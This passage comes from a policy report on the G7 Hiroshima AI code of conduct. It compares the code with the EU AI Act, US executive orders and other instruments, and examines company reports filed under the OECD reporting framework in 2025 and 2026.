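A better text would still have met a legal obstacle, because under Article 55 only European harmonised standards confer a presumption of conformity. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. After the first draft of the EU code came out in November 2024, Laura Caroli wrote in CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that she expected the code to have similar effects to a presumption of conformity, but that it was "not legally possible to phrase it like that". The EU has since settled the matter in an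 amendment to the Act. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Since the EU's own code can't confer that status, the G7 code can't either.

Only a looser kind of recognition remained. Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage codes of practice "taking into account international approaches", which could easily include the G7's. However, the AI Office's first draft of the EU code gave as examples standards and metrics from AI safety institutes and standard-setting organisations. The commitments in the final safety chapter refer to international standards, the network of AI safety institutes and a RAND report on protecting model weights, but not to the Hiroshima code.

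By then the EU had set up its own drafting process. Caroli reported that about 1,000 participants attended the first plenary in September 2024, with the OECD and other international bodies invited as observers, and that a call for input drew more than 400 contributions. The resulting code contains 40 measures on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). This is roughly what CSIS had asked the G7 to do: turn principles into checkable tasks.

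A company can still use its work under the G7 code in Europe. If it doesn't follow the EU code or a harmonised standard, it has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", and it could submit the tests and policies it adopted for the G7. The Commission would judge them against the Act, and following the G7 code would not itself count as compliance. Moving from the EU code to the G7 code is easier, because a developer that follows the EU code's safety chapter will have done most of what the G7 asks on testing and would mainly need to publish more of the results.

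### Why did the US order disappear?

The executive order had a firmer legal basis than the G7 code but did not last as long. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government make demands of companies for national defence, to impose a reporting duty without a new vote in Congress. The next president could therefore remove the duty without a vote as well. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an order of 20 January 2025 rescinded Biden's order. That was President Trump's first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

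American officials told CSIS that the G7's work helped their regulatory efforts, and CSIS counted the executive order among the effects of that work. But the order and the G7 code appeared on the same day, so they are better seen as products of the same discussions. Both address risks including biological weapons, hacking and self-replication, and both followed the White House commitments of that summer. The order's revocation ended the American reporting duty but did not affect the G7 code, which is voluntary and imposes no legal duties that could be repealed.

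Federal policy has since moved closer to the G7's voluntary method, though on a narrower subject. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine certain new models for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access. The government selects the models using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyber operations. The Congressional Research Service warned that coverage would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. Earlier agreements giving NIST access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models had a similar weakness, because they did not include every frontier developer or provide for public transparency.

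The government has used compulsion despite the voluntary system. According to the same report, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. For developers, such an intervention is in some ways less predictable than the revoked order, which set out in advance what a company had to report and when the duty applied.

### What did Bletchley add?

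The Bletchley Declaration's main achievement was its broad participation. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to it, including China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. New Zealand joined in October 2024. By contrast, the Hiroshima Friends Group initially included neither China nor any African country.

The participants in the Bletchley summit also agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. It was remarkable that both China and the United States endorsed this statement. But the participants' promises concern what governments will do together, such as studying the risks, building public expertise and meeting again. For companies, they only "note the relevance" of cooperation on common principles and codes of conduct.

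The G7 code is specific enough for a safety team to use as a loose checklist, unlike the Bletchley Declaration, but China signed the declaration and had no part in writing the code. In their 2024 report for CSIS, Habuka and Socol de la Osa saw the smaller membership as an advantage because democracies can build on common values and most of the global companies developing advanced AI are based in G7 countries. That is a fair reason to start with the G7, but it does not help with Chinese developers, whose models can cause harm across borders as American ones can, and the Bletchley text is too general to fill the gap.

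### Where does the code stand among later instruments?

Later instruments go further than the code on several points. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to define thresholds of intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The G7 code contains no such rule, though the Seoul commitments are also voluntary. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024, will bind the states that ratify it, but it needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. It also lets each state choose how to deal with private companies. The G7 itself turned mainly to AI adoption in 2025. California went furthest towards making the code's recommendations compulsory. Its law SB 53,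 signed in September 2025 and applicable since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the revoked federal order. The largest of them must publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In December 2025 Trump responded to such state laws with an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which cannot repeal them by itself but set up a task force to challenge them in court.

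## Have companies reported under the code, and what do their reports show?

By the end of November 2026, organisations had published 60 reports on how they apply the code, and most of the leading American developers had filed at least one. The reports describe many policies and committees, but outsiders can rarely tell from them how well any of it works.

### How the Reporting Framework works

In March 2024, G7 ministers under Italy's presidency committed to developing ways to monitor voluntary use of the code, with the OECD's help. The OECD then developed a questionnaire with advice from a task force of 17 organisations. According to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the task force included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, so several of the companies helped to shape the questions they would be asked to answer. Their involvement probably made the questions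 easier to answer, and perhaps gentler.

Twenty organisations from 10 countries tried out a draft of the OECD's reporting framework between 9 July and 6 September 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting*. The OECD launched the finished version in February 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris.

The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions in seven sections, covering risk identification, risk management and security, transparency reports, governance and incidents, the labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. Each section corresponds to some of the code's 11 actions. The first question is how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". The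 G7 did not define that phrase in the code, so the OECD leaves each company to supply its own definition. Another is a yes-or-no question about whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks, so a company that reads them every day and one that looked at a few last year could both answer yes.

An organisation fills in the form online, and the OECD publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name. The OECD states on its reporting portal that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publication. A false answer could still embarrass a company if a journalist or former employee exposed it. Participants can receive recognition under a Hiroshima AI Process brand, but the OECD says this doesn't certify compliance with the code.

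Some of the process's own supporters could not take part. Under the eligibility rules, an organisation had to be based in a country that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that had adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, counted 13 Friends Group countries that these rules excluded. They included Laos, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, all founding members of the group. (For three EU members on the list, the position was uncertain.)

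### Who reported in the first year?

The OECD published the first 19 reports in spring 2025, and a twentieth followed in late May. Four more had arrived by late November. Of these 24 organisations, nine were Japanese, seven American, two Canadian and two German, and one each came from Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. The Indian IT company Infosys filed the twenty-fifth report in December. According to CAIDP, the total was still 25 on 4 May 2026, so only five organisations had joined since late May 2025.

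The annex by Bogen and colleagues shows that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported. Meta, Mistral AI and Elon Musk's xAI did not, although Meta and Mistral had been members of the task force. Fewer than half of the task force's members reported. That figure slightly understates the companies' participation, because the task force also included a French testing laboratory and SaferAI, a non-profit, neither of which develops advanced AI.

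Some of the other participants had little to do with the "most advanced" systems for which the G7 wrote the code. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea filed a 14-page report, and three of the 24 organisations had fewer than 10 employees. A small consultancy can learn from reporting, but its report adds little to public knowledge of the most dangerous models. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how well the framework works. It matters much more whether the few companies that train those models take part, and what they disclose.

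### What did the first reports contain?

The OECD analysed the first 20 reports in September 2025 and summarised the practices they described under each of the seven headings. Writing for the news service MLex, Hersey (2025) noted in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* that the analysis showed wide variation, partly because the questionnaire had little structure. The companies also emphasised that EU legislation influences how they govern AI.

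That last finding makes it harder to credit the code with the practices in the reports. If a company built its testing programme to prepare for the EU AI Act and then described it to the OECD, the report shows that the programme fits the code, but not that the company would have acted differently without the code.

Bogen and colleagues made a broader study. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed people who work on AI, and interviewed some of the framework's designers, civil society representatives, and staff at major developers and deployers. The survey drew 110 responses, but the team recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the sample does not represent the AI community as a whole. The findings about the reports are more reliable because the reports are public and anyone can check the findings against them. The study was fairly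 critical, although Google, Microsoft and Amazon are donors to Brookings and one author had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time of publication.

The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and their length did not reflect a company's importance to AI safety. In the study's annex, Microsoft has the longest report. OpenAI's is 30 pages, Google's 28 and Anthropic's 10, four fewer than the Korean school's. A short report is not necessarily bad, since the developer may already have published hundreds of pages about its models. About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents, and some gave links instead of answers, so readers have to piece the answers together from web pages that the company can change or delete.

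The organisations also disagreed about what to describe. Thirteen wrote about company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on specific models. Eight answered mainly as developers and six as deployers, while the rest took a mixture of approaches. A bank trying to choose the safer of two suppliers would learn something about both from their reports, but could not rank them if one described how it tested a particular model and the other described the ethics committee that oversees all its products.

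Bogen and colleagues found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify", even when they were more detailed than others. Companies described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores. They tended to confirm that they had policies on privacy without explaining how they keep personal details out of training data. Most did not clearly separate measures already in place from plans and pilot projects. This may be the most serious defect for anyone monitoring the code, because it can be hard to tell whether a company already tests its models properly or only plans to.

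The lack of detail was partly due to the questions, many of which took the form "Does your organization do X?" and invited yes-or-no answers. But according to the study, large developers under heavy public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms, even though they had the staff to answer fully, and referred readers to documents they had written for other purposes.

### Why did companies take part?

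*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) draws on interviews that researchers at three Japanese universities held with people at 11 of the first 19 participants. The interviews took place online in April and May 2025, lasted 30 to 45 minutes, and were mostly with the employees responsible for drafting the reports. Seven of the companies were Japanese, and the others were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. In June, most of the interviewees discussed the findings with officials and academics at a meeting the researchers held in Tokyo. All 11 companies had chosen to report and agreed to be interviewed, so the interviews can't show why Meta or Mistral did not take part.

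The interviewees had written for different readers. Some wanted recognition from the G7 and the OECD, or hoped to influence national regulators. Companies that sell to other businesses wanted to give customers information they could use in procurement. Others wrote for the general public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs.

Many interviewees also said that reporting benefited their company internally, because answering the questions required staff to find out what other departments were doing, agree on who was responsible and collect policies in one place. Bogen and colleagues found that reporting could help organisations spot gaps in their governance. This benefit is plausible, particularly for a telecommunications company that uses AI in a dozen departments. Companies with extensive public documentation probably gained less, since some interviewees said they could answer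 mainly by rearranging what they had already published.

There is less evidence that reporting changed company policy. Bogen and colleagues asked organisations that had reported whether the process had encouraged internal changes, with yes, maybe and no as the possible answers, but their findings do not include a count of the responses. They recommend that future reports explain how a company's governance has changed over time.

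Participants in Tokyo disagreed most sharply about scoring the reports. Some objected strongly when Ema and colleagues presented evaluation criteria and a sample ranking. The researchers concluded that simple rankings could discourage companies from taking part. They preferred to treat a report as "credit for transparency efforts", account for differences between industries, and leave audits to other schemes.

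The OECD set up the framework partly so that people could compare how companies reduce risks. Without comparisons, a company that spends heavily on safety gets roughly the same credit as one that writes well about it. Bogen and colleagues noted this problem too, arguing that a good report improves a company's reputation only if readers can see that its practices are better than its competitors', and that companies with weaker practices have little reason to support such comparisons. There is still a good case against a single league table. A telecommunications operator has no reason to describe tests for biological weapons in as much detail as OpenAI, and ranking reports by length or number of measures would encourage padding. Separate comparisons for developers of the largest models, other developers and deployers would address the fairest part of this objection.

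### How did companies do on an earlier set of promises?

Researchers have scored companies on the 2023 White House commitments, on which the G7 code builds, but no comparable outside assessment has been done for the code itself. In August 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues published *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on the eight commitments, based on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

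These results apply only partly to the code. Many of the promises are similar, including testing, labelling AI-generated content and protecting model weights, and several of the same companies have reported to the OECD. But the 16 companies each made a specific public pledge to the US government, whereas the G7 code has no signing procedure. Many of the organisations that report to the OECD also did not make the White House commitments.

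The scores measure disclosure, too. A zero for security means that the researchers found no public evidence of the promised measures. A company could have excellent security but withhold the details because they might help thieves. Still, the study shows that outsiders can score voluntary promises if someone breaks them down into specific questions, and that companies that made the same promises differ greatly in how much evidence they provide.

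### What changed in version 2.0?

The OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. According to the OECD (2026), version 2.0 distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. This addresses one of the main complaints from the first round. Version 2.0 is also simpler for small companies and includes questions about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

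The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (November 2026) explains that several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers. Readers can count how many organisations report a practice and then read how each one describes it, which should make comparison much easier. The change doesn't make the reports easier to verify, because a ticked box is as hard to check as a paragraph, and the OECD still publishes reports without reviewing them.

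By the time the new version launched, more than 50 organisations had promised to use it. They included Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, Meta or xAI. The next day the G7 digital ministers (2026) commended the revised framework and noted "significantly broader private sector engagement" in it. At that point the engagement consisted mostly of pledges, as the number of published reports had barely changed since the previous November.

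Organisations have filed reports under the code, but more slowly than their pledges suggested. The OECD's portal listed 35 reports for 2026 by the end of November, 31 of them published on 2 October. Only about 20 of the roughly 55 organisations on the pledge list had filed one. More may do so, since the OECD accepts reports at any time. It originally set a deadline of 1 September for inclusion in its next review, but now plans to use reports that arrive by 15 January 2027.

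The pledge list also didn't reliably predict which companies would report. Anthropic reported though it wasn't on the list, and Amazon and Mistral had pledged but hadn't reported by the end of November. The table combines page counts from Bogen and colleagues with entries on the OECD's portal.

| Developer | Report in 2025 | Report in 2026, by 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes, 23 pages | No |
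| Anthropic | Yes, 10 pages | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes, 28 pages | Apparently yes |
| Meta | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes, 60 pages | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | No |
| OpenAI | Yes, 30 pages | Yes |
| xAI | No | No |

At least 15 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 did so again in 2026. SoftBank, Preferred Networks, Amazon and the Israeli model developer AI21 were among those that had not. The OECD invites yearly updates but can't require them, so following a company's practices over time depends on its willingness to keep reporting.

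The most obvious newcomers in 2026 were ten French organisations, including the Paris transport operator RATP. No French organisation had reported in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of version 2.0. Similarly, Japan, which started the Hiroshima process, had supplied the largest group in the first round. Encouragement from a company's own government probably has a strong influence on whether it takes part. That would also help explain why the French presidency brought in many small and medium-sized firms but not Meta or xAI.

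The new format has produced more precise findings. *Governing agentic AI*, by Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi, published by the OECD on 1 December 2026, examined the 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September. Twenty-six of the organisations build or deploy AI agents, and 20 of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight described assessments of the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to. One of the eight was a business with fewer than 10 employees.

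This count would hardly have been possible under Version 1.0. It points to a practical weakness, because an agent built on a well-tested model can still do damage if its owner gives it access to the wrong database. However, the other 18 organisations may carry out such assessments without mentioning them, and nobody has checked that the eight do what they described.
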